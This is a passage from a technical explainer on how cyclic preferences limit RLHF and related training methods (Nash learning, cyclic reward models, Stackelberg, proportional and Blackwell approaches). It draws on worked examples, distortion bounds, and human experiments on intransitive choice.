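Replacing M with the larger D × A(w) gives D² × A(w) ≥ A(best). Gölz and colleagues therefore bound RLHF's distortion by D², which grows like β²/4. Alipour and Goyal use a sharper version of the second inequality, D × A(w) ≥ A(best) − M. Adding this to the first inequality gives 2D × A(w) ≥ A(best), so the distortion is at most 2D, which is close to β when β is large. This bound is lower than D² only when D is more than 2, which requires β to be more than about 3.8.

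Gölz and colleagues also construct a case in which RLHF does worse than D. Nearly every comparison includes the same middling option. The best option ties with it and a poor one narrowly beats it, so the poor one gets the highest score. At β = 5, this can happen when the best option has an average utility of 0.034 and the poor one 0.010. A tiny change in the votes would make the middling option beat the best one. Each step from the best option to the middling one to the poor one would then go to the winner, but average utility would fall to less than a third of its starting value.

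This table compares the limits. Each number is a worst-case factor by which average utility can fall short of the best possible.

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee with one comparison per user | RLHF's distortion is at least | RLHF's distortion is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

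Some methods that search for an equilibrium instead of fitting scores achieve the figure in the second column. The RLHF figures also apply to leaderboards that rank chatbots by fitted scores, if the two chatbots in each comparison are drawn independently.

### When the policy must stay close to its starting point

Gölz and colleagues replace RLHF's penalty for moving too far from the starting model with an equivalent limit on the distance. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over answers x of π(x) × ln(π(x)/π₀(x)), where π₀(x) and π(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after training. They compare RLHF with the best policy within the same limit and show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

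The proof needs only three answers. This is how it works at β = 10.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 0.045% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.100 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 |
| Probability of beating c | 0.035% | 0.050% | – |

Answer a is far better than b on average and beats it in 73% of direct comparisons. But b beats c slightly more often than a does. The tiny minority almost always picks b over c, whereas it is indifferent between a and c. The majority is more likely to pick a over c than b over c, but both probabilities are close to zero, so this adds almost nothing to a's win rate against c.

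Suppose the developer draws c for comparison more than 3,100 times as often as a or b. Almost all the evidence about a and b then comes from their comparisons with c, so the reward model scores b above a. This does no harm if the policy can move freely, because c has the highest score and is also the best answer.

But suppose the starting model gives a and b about half the time each and almost never gives c. With a distance limit of 1, the policy can switch entirely to a or to b, since either switch is a distance of only about ln 2, or 0.69. If c starts with probability ε, the limit keeps its probability after training to at most 2/ln(1/ε), which is negligible when ε is small enough. RLHF therefore switches almost entirely to b, while the best policy within the limit switches almost entirely to a. The best policy's average utility is about e^β/(10β) times that of the RLHF policy, which is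 220 times at β = 10 and nearly 22,000 times at β = 15.

In this extreme case, the judges see c in almost every comparison, but the model almost never produces it. To make c's share negligible at β = 10, the proof sets ε below e^(−44,000). Developers often collect comparisons between the model's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers are sampled with the starting model's own probabilities. Their only lower bound for that case is about β.

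The loss can be even larger if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently. Gölz and colleagues take the first m options of their infinite sequence and compare almost only neighbouring ones. The fitted scores then rise along the sequence, as they did in the rotating example, and RLHF chooses the last option. Since average utility approaches zero as the sequence gets longer, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any value of β, even if the policy can move freely.

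### Worst cases and ordinary data

A distortion of 2.5 means that some population exists for which a method loses close to 60% of the available utility, not that RLHF or any other method usually loses that much. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might pick their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, which would make β about 4.6 and D about 2.34. They call this a "quite reasonable" guarantee for the worst case. At that β, each new option in the rescaled rotating example would narrowly lose.

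A realistic β is hard to know. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants' repeated choices matched their first choices 68% of the time, as we would expect if they picked the better response 80% of the time. That 80% could result from a low β or from responses of similar quality, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

Alipour and Goyal object to the use of ratios. Users in the model respond to differences in utility, so adding 0.1 to all of a user's utilities doesn't change their choices, but does change the ratio between two options' average utilities. In the impossibility proof at β = 5, the special option's average utility is 2.53 times that of the others, but only 0.015 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

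The loss from a winning step is still limited when measured by differences in utility. The two straight lines behind the lemma imply that users' total losses from such a step are at most D times their total gains. In the rescaled rotating example, each step has losses of 0.6 and gains of 0.4, a ratio of 1.5, compared with a limit of 2.53 at β = 5. At that β, one winning step can lower average utility by at most about 0.21, which happens when about 42% of users drop from 1 to 0 and the rest rise from 0 to about 0.35. That is a serious loss, so the problem remains even if we measure it by differences instead of ratios.

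The worst cases also require users to disagree strongly. Brodkey and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for methods whose policy no other policy beats by more than a small margin. The policy's average utility falls short of the best possible by at most D − 1 times the amount users lose by sharing the best single policy instead of each getting their favourite, plus a term for the margin. If nearly everyone has the same favourite answer, and the policy is free to choose it, the distortion is close to 1.

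They also tested methods on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person and using separate ratings to measure utility. Nash learning from human feedback, which reaches the guarantee of D for the population as a whole, had an average distortion of 1.28 in whichever group it served worst. A version that could treat groups differently reduced this to 1.08. These losses are modest, but a choice between four coffees is unlikely to involve the rare, severe harms in the Pell Grant example. Because the researchers simulated the comparisons, the experiment also doesn't show whether people choose more consistently when more is at stake.

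## Training methods that limit the loss

A developer can respond to losses from cycles by making better use of the comparisons. To learn how much people care, the developer has to ask judges a different question or ask the same judges many times.

### Treating comparisons as a game

Paul Christiano made an early proposal of the first kind in *Optimizing with comparisons*, a page on Arbital from his AI control blog. He found it hard to imagine giving an action an absolute score, because the right score depends on what the system can do and what else it could have done. He instead had the judge compare two actions, a and a′, and report a number C(a, a′) between −1 and 1, positive if a is better and negative if a′ is better. The model produces the two actions independently, and training adjusts it to improve the first while treating the second as fixed.

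If the judge's comparisons are transitive, training on them leads to the best action. If they aren't, Christiano argued, we can treat them as payoffs in a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If training converges, it then reaches the game's equilibrium, a possibly random choice of actions that no other choice beats on average.

He thought this was the only solution that could be sensible if we have only comparisons, though he added that it might not be. If the model uses an action x at equilibrium, then for any rival y there is some plausible action z against which x does better than y does. This reassured him, because it means no rival is reliably better than x. He was happy with this even if judges report only which action is better and not by how much.

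Option 3 in the rotating example fails Christiano's test, because option 0 does at least as well as option 3 against all four options. But option 3 in the fixed-minority example passes easily despite having the lowest average utility, because the test only protects against options that lose votes.

### Maximal lotteries and the rotating example

Voting theorists call this equilibrium a maximal lottery, and Fishburn studied it in 1984. It comes from a game in which two players each pick an option, at random if they like, without seeing the other's pick. The first player scores the margin between the two options, which is the share of votes for their own option minus the share for the other player's. A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability of being picked so that the player's worst average margin is as high as possible. Since both players face the same game, that worst margin is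 zero, so a maximal lottery at least ties with every option on average. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it.

These are the margins in the rotating example:

| | Against option 0 | Against option 1 | Against option 2 | Against option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Option 1 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Option 2 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Option 3 | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
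| Equal mix of options 0, 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The equal mix of options 0, 1 and 2 ties with each of them and beats option 3, so it is a maximal lottery. It is the only one, because any policy that sometimes picks option 3 loses to the equal mix, and any unequal mix of options 0, 1 and 2 loses to one of them.

The mix has an average utility of −1/3. RLHF does worse if the developer compares only successive options, because it then picks option 3, which has an average utility of −1. If the developer instead compares all pairs equally often, RLHF picks option 0, whose average utility of 0 is higher than the mix's.

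The mix also affects users unequally. Users 1, 2 and 3 get average utilities of −5/3, −1/3 and 1, so two of the three would be better off if the chatbot always chose option 0. The votes don't show this, because each judge sees one draw from the mix and picks the better answer.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a language model. It usually adds RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, write the goal of the first player π₁ against the second player π₂ as maximising

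P(π₁ beats π₂) − τ × KL(π₁, π₀) + τ × KL(π₂, π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The second player tries to make the same quantity small. At equilibrium both players use the same policy, so the developer needs to train only one model.

In practice, the model usually plays against itself:

1. The current model writes several answers to each request.
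2. A preference model, which predicts which of two answers a judge would pick, compares each answer with the others. The average result estimates the answer's win rate against the current model.
3. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × win rate), where η sets the step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. The new model becomes the opponent in the next round.

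Suppose a model starts by giving each option in the rotating example a quarter of the time. If comparing an option with itself counts as half a win, the win rates for options 0 to 3 are 62.5%, 54.2%, 45.8% and 37.5%, so option 0's share grows fastest at first. Once option 0 is common, option 1 does best because it beats option 0, and then option 2 does best because it beats option 1. Option 3's share keeps shrinking relative to option 0's. The other three can keep taking turns doing best, but with small enough steps, their shares averaged over all rounds approach one third each.

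Huang and colleagues prove this kind of convergence for the average of the policies over T rounds, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T. A developer who releases only the last round's model may get a different result. The penalty helps with this problem. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove that a penalised version converges exponentially fast if the step size is right. They also show that when preferences are only slightly cyclic, the first round nearly reproduces RLHF, and that the second round makes most of the correction for cycles. In the rotating example, the first-round win rates likewise follow the order of the Borda count.

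Self-play can miss good answers that the model almost never writes. Nan and colleagues construct a case in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. With a penalty strength of τ = 0.01, their bound means that one standard method fails at least half the time even with 9 billion samples. Their own method looks for opponents that expose gaps in what the model has learned. A simplified version of it beat the methods they compared it with on an 8-billion-parameter model, but their theorem about the method's efficiency doesn't cover that version.

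### Why the best guarantee can give a worse answer

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of at most D, the lowest that any method can guarantee with one comparison per user. The proof is short once we have their linearization lemma. The equilibrium policy π wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy, so the lemma gives

0 ≤ (β/4) × A(π) − h × A(best),

and therefore A(π) ≥ A(best)/D. RLHF has no such guarantee because its winner only has to do well against an average opponent, and may lose badly to the best one.

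The argument also holds when the policy must stay close to the starting model, since the best permitted policy is one of the permitted opponents. In the earlier case where RLHF switched almost entirely to the poor answer b, answer a beats b in 73% of direct comparisons, so Nash learning switches to answer a.

This guarantee limits the worst loss over all possible populations, but it doesn't ensure that Nash learning beats RLHF for every population. In the version of the rotating example with utilities between 0 and 1 and β = 10, the equilibrium probabilities of options 0, 1 and 2 are about 26%, 48% and 26%. The equilibrium's average utility is 0.533, compared with 0.6 for option 0, the best option. The ratio is 1.125, well within the limit of 5.

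Nash learning can also pick an alternative with higher average utility than RLHF does. In the earlier example with average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2, RLHF picks the second alternative because it beats the third so reliably, while Nash learning picks the first, which beats both of the others.

The guarantee assumes the developer has some comparisons for every pair of options. If judges compare only successive options, the data include no comparison of option 2 with option 0, so the preference model has to extrapolate. If it extrapolates as the Bradley–Terry model does, it predicts that option 3 beats every other option, and Nash learning picks option 3 too.

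Choosing the equilibrium policy does not prevent the loss in the fixed-minority example. Option 3 beats each of the other options by a margin of 1/3, so any policy that sometimes picks another option loses to option 3. The equilibrium is therefore to always pick option 3, which has an average utility of −1. A method that uses only votes cannot distinguish this example from the version where average utility rises and option 3 is the best choice.

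Koriyama and Liang also criticize Nash learning as more pessimistic than RLHF because it prepares for the worst opponent, and they doubt that this is always the right aim for a chatbot. The shares at equilibrium can also look odd. For example, in the three-answer cycle, 45% of people rank the answers a, b, c, 35% rank them b, c, a and 20% rank them c, a, b. The equilibrium gives a 60% of the time, b 10% and c 30%, although more people rank b first than c. If a first choice is worth 2, a second 1 and a last 0, b has the highest average utility, at 1.15. Its share is small because, in a cycle of three, each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, and c beats a only narrowly.

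### Reward models that can represent a cycle

Nash learning needs a preference model that can represent cycles. A network that reads two answers together and predicts which is preferred can do this. However, comparing K answers takes on the order of K² predictions, and each prediction can depend on which answer comes first.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a cheaper one, the General Preference Model. Its simplest version gives answer i two numbers, pᵢ and qᵢ, and takes the log-odds that i beats j to be

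s(i, j) = pᵢqⱼ − qᵢpⱼ.

If q is the same constant c for every answer, the score pᵢqⱼ − qᵢpⱼ becomes c(pᵢ − pⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model. But if the points (p, q) for three answers are spaced evenly around a circle centred on zero, each answer beats the next. A radius of about 0.9 gives every win a probability of two thirds. Larger versions add up the results from several such pairs of numbers. With enough pairs, the model can match any set of win probabilities between 0 and 1, and it still processes each answer only once.

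The researchers tested it on preference cycles built from a dataset that scores answers separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It predicted 100% of the choices in all four tests, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry models. A model that gives each answer a single score can get at most two of the three choices in such a cycle right. On RewardBench, a test of ordinary preferences, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

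The benefit for the trained chatbot is less clear. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers with a reference model's, chatbots trained with the General Preference Model had higher raw win rates than the Bradley–Terry versions in all twelve reported pairings, but they also tended to write longer answers. After the benchmark's correction for length, they did worse in ten of the twelve.

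The two-number version can't represent an answer that beats all three members of a cycle. On the plot, an answer beats only those that lie within half a turn of it in one direction, and three answers within the same half-turn can't form a cycle. Huang and colleagues' Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model solves this by adding back an ordinary score r:

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The last term comes from the General Preference Model, where vᵢ is answer i's list of numbers and W is a fixed pattern of signs. A good enough answer can now have a score high enough to outweigh any cycle. On RewardBench 2, the combined model scored 70.95% with an 8-billion-parameter network, compared with 70.10% for Bradley–Terry and 70.08% for the General Preference Model.

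Huang and colleagues also changed how training weights the ordinary scores and the cyclic term. In the first round, the ordinary scores get double weight and the cyclic term gets none. Both weights then move gradually towards 1. In one setting, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 43.0% to 44.75%. These modest gains are in predicting or winning comparisons, so they provide little evidence about average utility.

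### Other ways to use the same votes

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* has a Leader give an answer and a Follower, who sees that answer, try to improve on it. The Leader learns to give answers that do well against the best reply. In the rotating example, options 0, 1 and 2 each win a third of comparisons with their best reply, while option 3 wins none, so the Leader may choose any of the first three. The Follower then moves around the cycle, which suits users who can ask again. If the three judges' rankings are equally common, a user is certain to see their favourite answer within three tries, compared with a 70% chance in three draws from the Nash mix.

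In tests on a small model, a trained preference model favoured the Follower's answers over a Nash-trained model's 59% of the time. Generating the Follower's answer after the Leader's takes extra computation, and the second answer can follow instructions less well. In a larger test, the Follower obeyed 62% of checkable instructions and the Leader 72%.

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that both RLHF and Nash learning can switch entirely to an answer that 50.1% of people prefer. They want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best. That share can't be calculated from pairwise votes alone, but it can't exceed the answer's lowest win probability against any rival, because people who like an answer best never vote against it. Their method makes each answer's probability proportional to this upper limit.

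Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Its choices beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. But every film that was somebody's favourite got at least 49% of its proportional share, while RLHF and Nash learning left some out completely. Developers can adjust a setting in the method to trade win rate against proportionality.

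In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for a policy that does as well as possible when judges compare answers on several criteria, such as checklist items, and an adversary chooses both the opponent and the criterion. Ordinary self-play doesn't solve this game, because the result depends on which player moves first. The paper's method limits how far the opponent can move from the starting model, which gives a formula for the opponent's best reply and leaves only one policy to train. An AI judge preferred the resulting 7-billion-parameter model to its starting model about three quarters of the time. On AlpacaEval, however, a version trained on one overall judgement scored slightly higher after correction for length (38.2% compared with 37.6%).

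The Blackwell approach can protect a minority if the developer knows who cast each vote and treats each user as a criterion. This table shows what each method does in the two examples, without a penalty or limit on distance.

| Method | Choice in the rotating example | Average utility | Choice in the fixed-minority example | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, successive pairs | Option 3 | −1 | Option 3 | −1 |
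| RLHF, all pairs | Option 0 | 0 | Option 3 | −1 |
| Nash learning | Options 0, 1 and 2 equally | −1/3 | Option 3 | −1 |
| Stackelberg Leader | Option 0, 1 or 2 | 0 to −2/3 | Option 3 | −1 |
| Population-proportional | Options 0, 1 and 2 equally | −1/3 | Option 3 40% of the time, each other option 20% | −0.6 |
| Blackwell, one criterion per user | Options 0, 1 and 2 equally | −1/3 | Options 0 and 3 equally | −0.5 |

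The last two methods lose less in the fixed-minority example because they hedge. They make the same choices in the version where average utility rises, and there they achieve averages of 3 and 2.5 instead of the 5 that option 3 offers. A developer may still prefer them for fairness, but neither method identifies who has more at stake.

### Asking how much better

If ratings equal users' utilities, they are the most direct way to find out whether average utility has fallen. Christiano doubted that people could produce such ratings. A judge would have to give different ratings to answers that differ slightly in quality, and the same rating to equally good answers seen at different times.

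Random errors in ratings cancel out, but they increase the number of users needed. To detect the fall in average utility from option 0 to option 1 with an estimate three standard errors from zero, a developer needs about 290 users if they rate both options without error, and about 450 if each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. With comparisons, a developer needs only 72 votes to conclude with equal confidence, but wrongly, that option 1 is better. Systematic differences in how people use the scale don't cancel out, however many users take part.

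A yardstick gives the numbers a common meaning, but it needs many levels, such as amounts of money. A single fixed item can't show how large a loss is. If option 0 is the yardstick in the fixed-minority example, every later option beats it by two votes to one, however large user 3's loss. Whitfill and Slocum used money as the yardstick in their willingness-to-pay question, which took labelers little extra time. But the question assumes that money means the same to everyone. A poor student might offer less than a rich one to keep the Pell Grant information, even though it matters far more to the poor student.

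The developer can instead compare each option with a gamble. The developer picks a very good outcome, with utility 1, and a very bad one, with utility 0. Each user chooses between the option for certain and a gamble that gives the good outcome with probability q and the bad one otherwise. A user who maximises expected utility takes the option if its utility is above q. If the developer draws q uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the chance that a user takes the option equals its utility for that user. The share of users who take it therefore equals its average utility.

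Suppose the two outcomes are worth 3 and −9 on the scale of the fixed-minority example. Then 75%, 72.2%, 69.4% and 66.7% of users take options 0 to 3, respectively, so the fall in average utility is visible in either-or choices. Gölz and colleagues mention a related result by Caragiannis and Procaccia (2011), who showed that if people vote for each option with a probability equal to its utility, counting votes gives an unbiased estimate of total utility.

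One choice gives little information about a user, so detecting the step from 75% to 72.2% at three standard errors takes about 4,500 users for each option. The method also assumes that people understand probabilities, that they don't simply dislike gambling, and that each of the two outcomes matters equally to everyone. If the developer uses each user's own best and worst options instead, the fall no longer shows up, as happened with rescaled ratings.

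### Asking the same person again

If the same person answers the same comparison many times, the developer can estimate the log-odds that they pick one option over the other. Under the model of noisy choice, the log-odds equal β times the difference in utility. In the rescaled rotating example at β = 5, the three users' log-odds for the first new option are 1, 1 and −3. The average is −1/3, which is negative because the new option has lower average utility.

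The −3 is hard to measure because the losing user picks the new option only 4.7% of the time. If that user answers 20 times, there is a 38% chance that they never pick it, which makes their estimated loss infinite. People may also remember their first answer. Gölz and colleagues allow for a user who repeats it every time, and asking that user again adds no information.

The method also assumes that everyone has the same β. If one user chooses more carefully than another, the careful user's choices will be more consistent, and the developer will mistake that consistency for stronger preferences.

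### Learning a range of scores

In distributional preference learning, which needs no new data, Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each answer's single score with a distribution of possible scores. Developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign that something hidden, such as who the judge is, may strongly affect how good the answer seems. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise this with r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than uncertainty about each one.

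They tried the method on their simulation with the numbers from 0 to 1, in which judges disagree only about numbers of 0.8 or more, and it correctly identified those numbers as the ones that hidden context affects. They also trained it on the mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, without telling it which were which, and it detected that the two goals conflicted. A developer can then rank answers by a low point in their distributions instead of the average. In the paper's tests, this greatly reduced how often the model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one.

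Caution of this kind doesn't recover average utility, and the votes don't always show which options are divisive. Suppose the model gives each option in the fixed-minority example a bell curve and treats the scores as independent. Two quite different sets of curves fit the votes equally well:

| | Option 0 | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit: mean | 0 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 43 |
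| First fit: standard deviation | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Second fit: mean | −43 | −4.3 | −0.43 | 0 |
| Second fit: standard deviation | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Both fits predict that each later option beats each earlier one between 65% and 67% of the time. If the developer ranks options by the score that each exceeds 90% of the time, option 0 comes first under the first fit and option 3 under the second.

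### Comparing new options with old ones

The easiest precaution is to compare each new option with some older ones as well as with its immediate predecessor. The developer can save each version's answers to a fixed set of requests, so the extra comparisons mainly take up the judges' time. In the rotating example, 72 votes between options 2 and 0 are enough to detect the problem at three standard errors.

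The old options need to include very old ones. In the version with 100 users, a developer who compares each new option with the original would first see it lose at step 51, with 49% of the vote. A small sample couldn't reliably distinguish that from a tie, but the new option's share keeps falling by one percentage point per step. The developer could also compare each option with those 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps back. This takes at most seven sets of comparisons per release, and at step 64 the new option gets only 36% of the vote against the original.

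The precaution detects cycles among the options compared. If those options include the original and users pick the better option in each comparison, it always detects a series of changes that leaves every user worse off. The extra comparisons also help training with either RLHF or Nash learning.

These methods don't help in the fixed-minority example, which has no cycle. To detect the fall in average utility there, the developer could ask roughly 290 users to rate both the original and the latest version on a scale that means the same to all of them.

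## Experiments on human and AI judges

Three options can beat each other in a circle even when the judges' own preferences are transitive. Careless answers, disagreement between people, or one person changing their mind can all produce these votes. Psychologists have argued since 1969 about how to separate these causes. Researchers who study AI judges face the same problem, and must also account for the tendency of many AI judges to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt.

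### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment designed to make people choose in a circle. He used five gambles, each with a single prize. From one gamble to the next, the prize got slightly smaller and the chance of winning slightly larger. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) repeated the experiment in *Transitivity of Preferences*, with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars:

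| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. The difference in odds between a and e is hard to ignore, so he expected them to choose e. Someone who does both prefers d to e, c to d, b to c and a to b, but also e to a. Following the first four preferences from e to a lowers the average payout at every step, from $10.27 to $8.17.

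Eighteen volunteers took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight who seemed most likely to show cyclic preferences. Each chose between all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering earlier answers. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it over the other more than half the time. By this standard, some participants' preferences formed cycles, and he concluded that an individual's preferences can be intransitive.

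### One person with changing preferences

Regenwetter and colleagues object that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if their preferences never do. In their example, a student offers a professor a choice between two meeting places at a time, from an alumni centre, a library and a coffee shop. She always picks the one closer to where she taught that day, and she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times each. Her ranking is consistent on each day, but her majority choices across the three days form a cycle, as those of Condorcet's three judges do.

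No single set of scores can fit her choices if the reward model doesn't know which day it is. The day is hidden context, so a developer could solve the problem by recording it. Recording the day wouldn't help with someone whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment.

Regenwetter and colleagues test for the second kind of person with a limit on choice frequencies. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three wins in a loop. So if a person always chooses by some ranking, even a different one each time, the three win probabilities add up to at most 2. The professor's add up to exactly 2, which is within the limit.

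Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one limit of this kind, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. Because Tversky had picked these eight out of 18 for their inconsistency, even that result could be chance. In the repeat experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues tested 18 students without screening. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets of five, giving 54 sets of results. Two of these, both from the same student, broke the limits significantly, and chance alone would produce two or three. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of randomly generated violations.

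The experiment also shows why researchers shouldn't only count cycles. Each student made enough choices in each set to form 200 groups of three, and someone who tossed a coin for every choice would produce about 50 cycles. The two significant results contained 29 and 46 cycles, while the results that passed the test contained from 0 to 55. A student who finds the gambles about equally good can produce many cycles without having a cyclic preference.

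### Asking twice in the same session

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum replies that tests based on limits on choice frequencies can miss real cycles. Suppose a person's preferences follow one cycle a third of the time, the reverse cycle another third, and an ordinary ranking the rest of the time. The two cycles cancel out, which leaves win probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 around the loop. The person passes the test and their majority choices are transitive, even though their preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

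In Birnbaum's method, people answer each question twice in the same short session. The method assumes that preferences don't change within a session, so any reversal is an error. If a person makes an error with probability e, they reverse themselves with probability 2e(1 − e), so a person who reverses 18% of their choices has an error rate of 10%. At that rate, someone with a transitive ranking has less than a 1% chance of producing the same cycle on both attempts, because they would have to make the same error twice and no others. Repeated cycles are therefore good evidence of cyclic preferences.

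In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) applied the method to an earlier experiment in which 100 people chose between gambles such as these:

| Gamble | Three equally likely prizes | Average prize |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

Butler and Pogrebna designed the gambles to detect people who choose whichever option is more likely to pay more, the rule that Samuelson criticised. Such a person prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. With these three gambles, nobody produced this cycle on both attempts, but 26 people produced the reverse cycle both times. Birnbaum estimates that about half of the participants truly had the reverse preferences, although his model fitted this set of gambles poorly. Three of the 11 sets showed convincing evidence of cycles, always in the reverse direction,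 and the estimates averaged 18% across all 11.

Comparing one answer from each of two chatbots amounts to following the likelier-winner rule, whether or not the judge would accept that rule. In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, where people could see all the prizes and odds, few followed the rule.

*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) examined whether a few people have cyclic preferences consistently or many have them occasionally. It analysed responses from 22 students, who each answered every question 60 times over 30 short sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. One of them followed the likelier-winner cycle an estimated 95% of the time, two followed it part of the time, and the other four sometimes followed the reverse cycle.

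One student made mostly transitive choices at first, but answered every question in the last eight sessions in line with the likelier-winner cycle. This student's overall choice frequencies still satisfied the limits that Regenwetter and colleagues use. The share of seven in 22 probably overstates how common such preferences are, because Birnbaum chose the gambles that had produced the most cycles before. Even with these gambles, 20 of the 22 students showed a transitive pattern most often.

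### Using response times

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) infers people's preferences from their choices and how long they take to make them. People usually answer faster when they have a strong preference. Under this method, a person counts as preferring x to y if, at every time limit, they would have chosen x within the limit at least as often as y.

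To see why this works, let V be the strength of a person's preference for x over y at the moment they choose. It is positive when they choose x and negative when they choose y, and it varies randomly around its average. If the person answers faster the further V is from zero, choosing x within a given time means that V was above some level s, and choosing y within that time means that it was below −s. The average of V is

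∫₀^∞ [P(V > s) − P(V < −s)] ds.

If x leads at every time limit, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average can't be negative either.

This rules out the professor's kind of explanation. If a person has a utility for each option at every moment, the average strength of preference between two options is the difference between their average utilities. These differences add up to zero around a loop of options, even if the utilities change from moment to moment, so they can't favour the next option at every step. However, the method assumes that equally strong preferences for x and y take equally long to express, which wouldn't hold for someone who quickly picks whatever looks familiar.

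Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments with gambles, one with 60 people and one with 30.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per person | 960 | 200 |
| Loops of options in which majority choices are intransitive | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| Loops in which response times settle every preference | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Share of those settled loops that are intransitive | 19.2% | 13.8% |

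The method confirmed 19% of the apparent violations in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The rest may be noise or real cycles, since the response times don't determine every preference involved.

The most frequent violations involved a chain of small trade-offs. For example, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, but then chose a much larger prize with much worse odds. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one Tversky expected. In both cycles, people judge small differences by one standard and large differences by another. This inconsistency is a risk for any developer who compares each version only with the previous one.

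### Human votes on chatbots

The training data developers collect often can't reveal a cycle. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labelers ranked several answers to each request, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. Most comparisons also had only one labeler, so there was usually no majority to measure. It is hard to use such data to check Liu and colleagues' theorem that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows.

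Researchers have therefore used Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a request, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses 57,477 of these comparisons. After dropping ties and then pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 remaining votes, it keeps 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots, an average of about 200 per pair. The votes on a pair come from different visitors with different requests.

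The analysis splits the log-odds of winning into a part that can be explained by giving each option a single score and a circular part, much as Jiang and colleagues split the margins. The circular part made up 4.2% of the total. Some of this would appear by chance even if single scores were correct, so the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model and simulated 2,000 sets of votes from it. The circular part averaged 2.5% in the simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them (p = 0.008). The excess is therefore probably real but small. After allowing for noise, the best single scores lose only about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison.

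The result doesn't show that any three chatbots beat each other in a circle, because the circular part also includes win rates that agree with a single ranking but are too large or small to fit a single set of scores. Pooling different people and requests can produce such win rates, and so can uneven attention. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an example in which a judge's true ranking is A above B above C, but the judge attends far more closely when comparing B with C. The judge favours the better option in every pair, but the fitted scores put B first because it beats C by such a wide margin.

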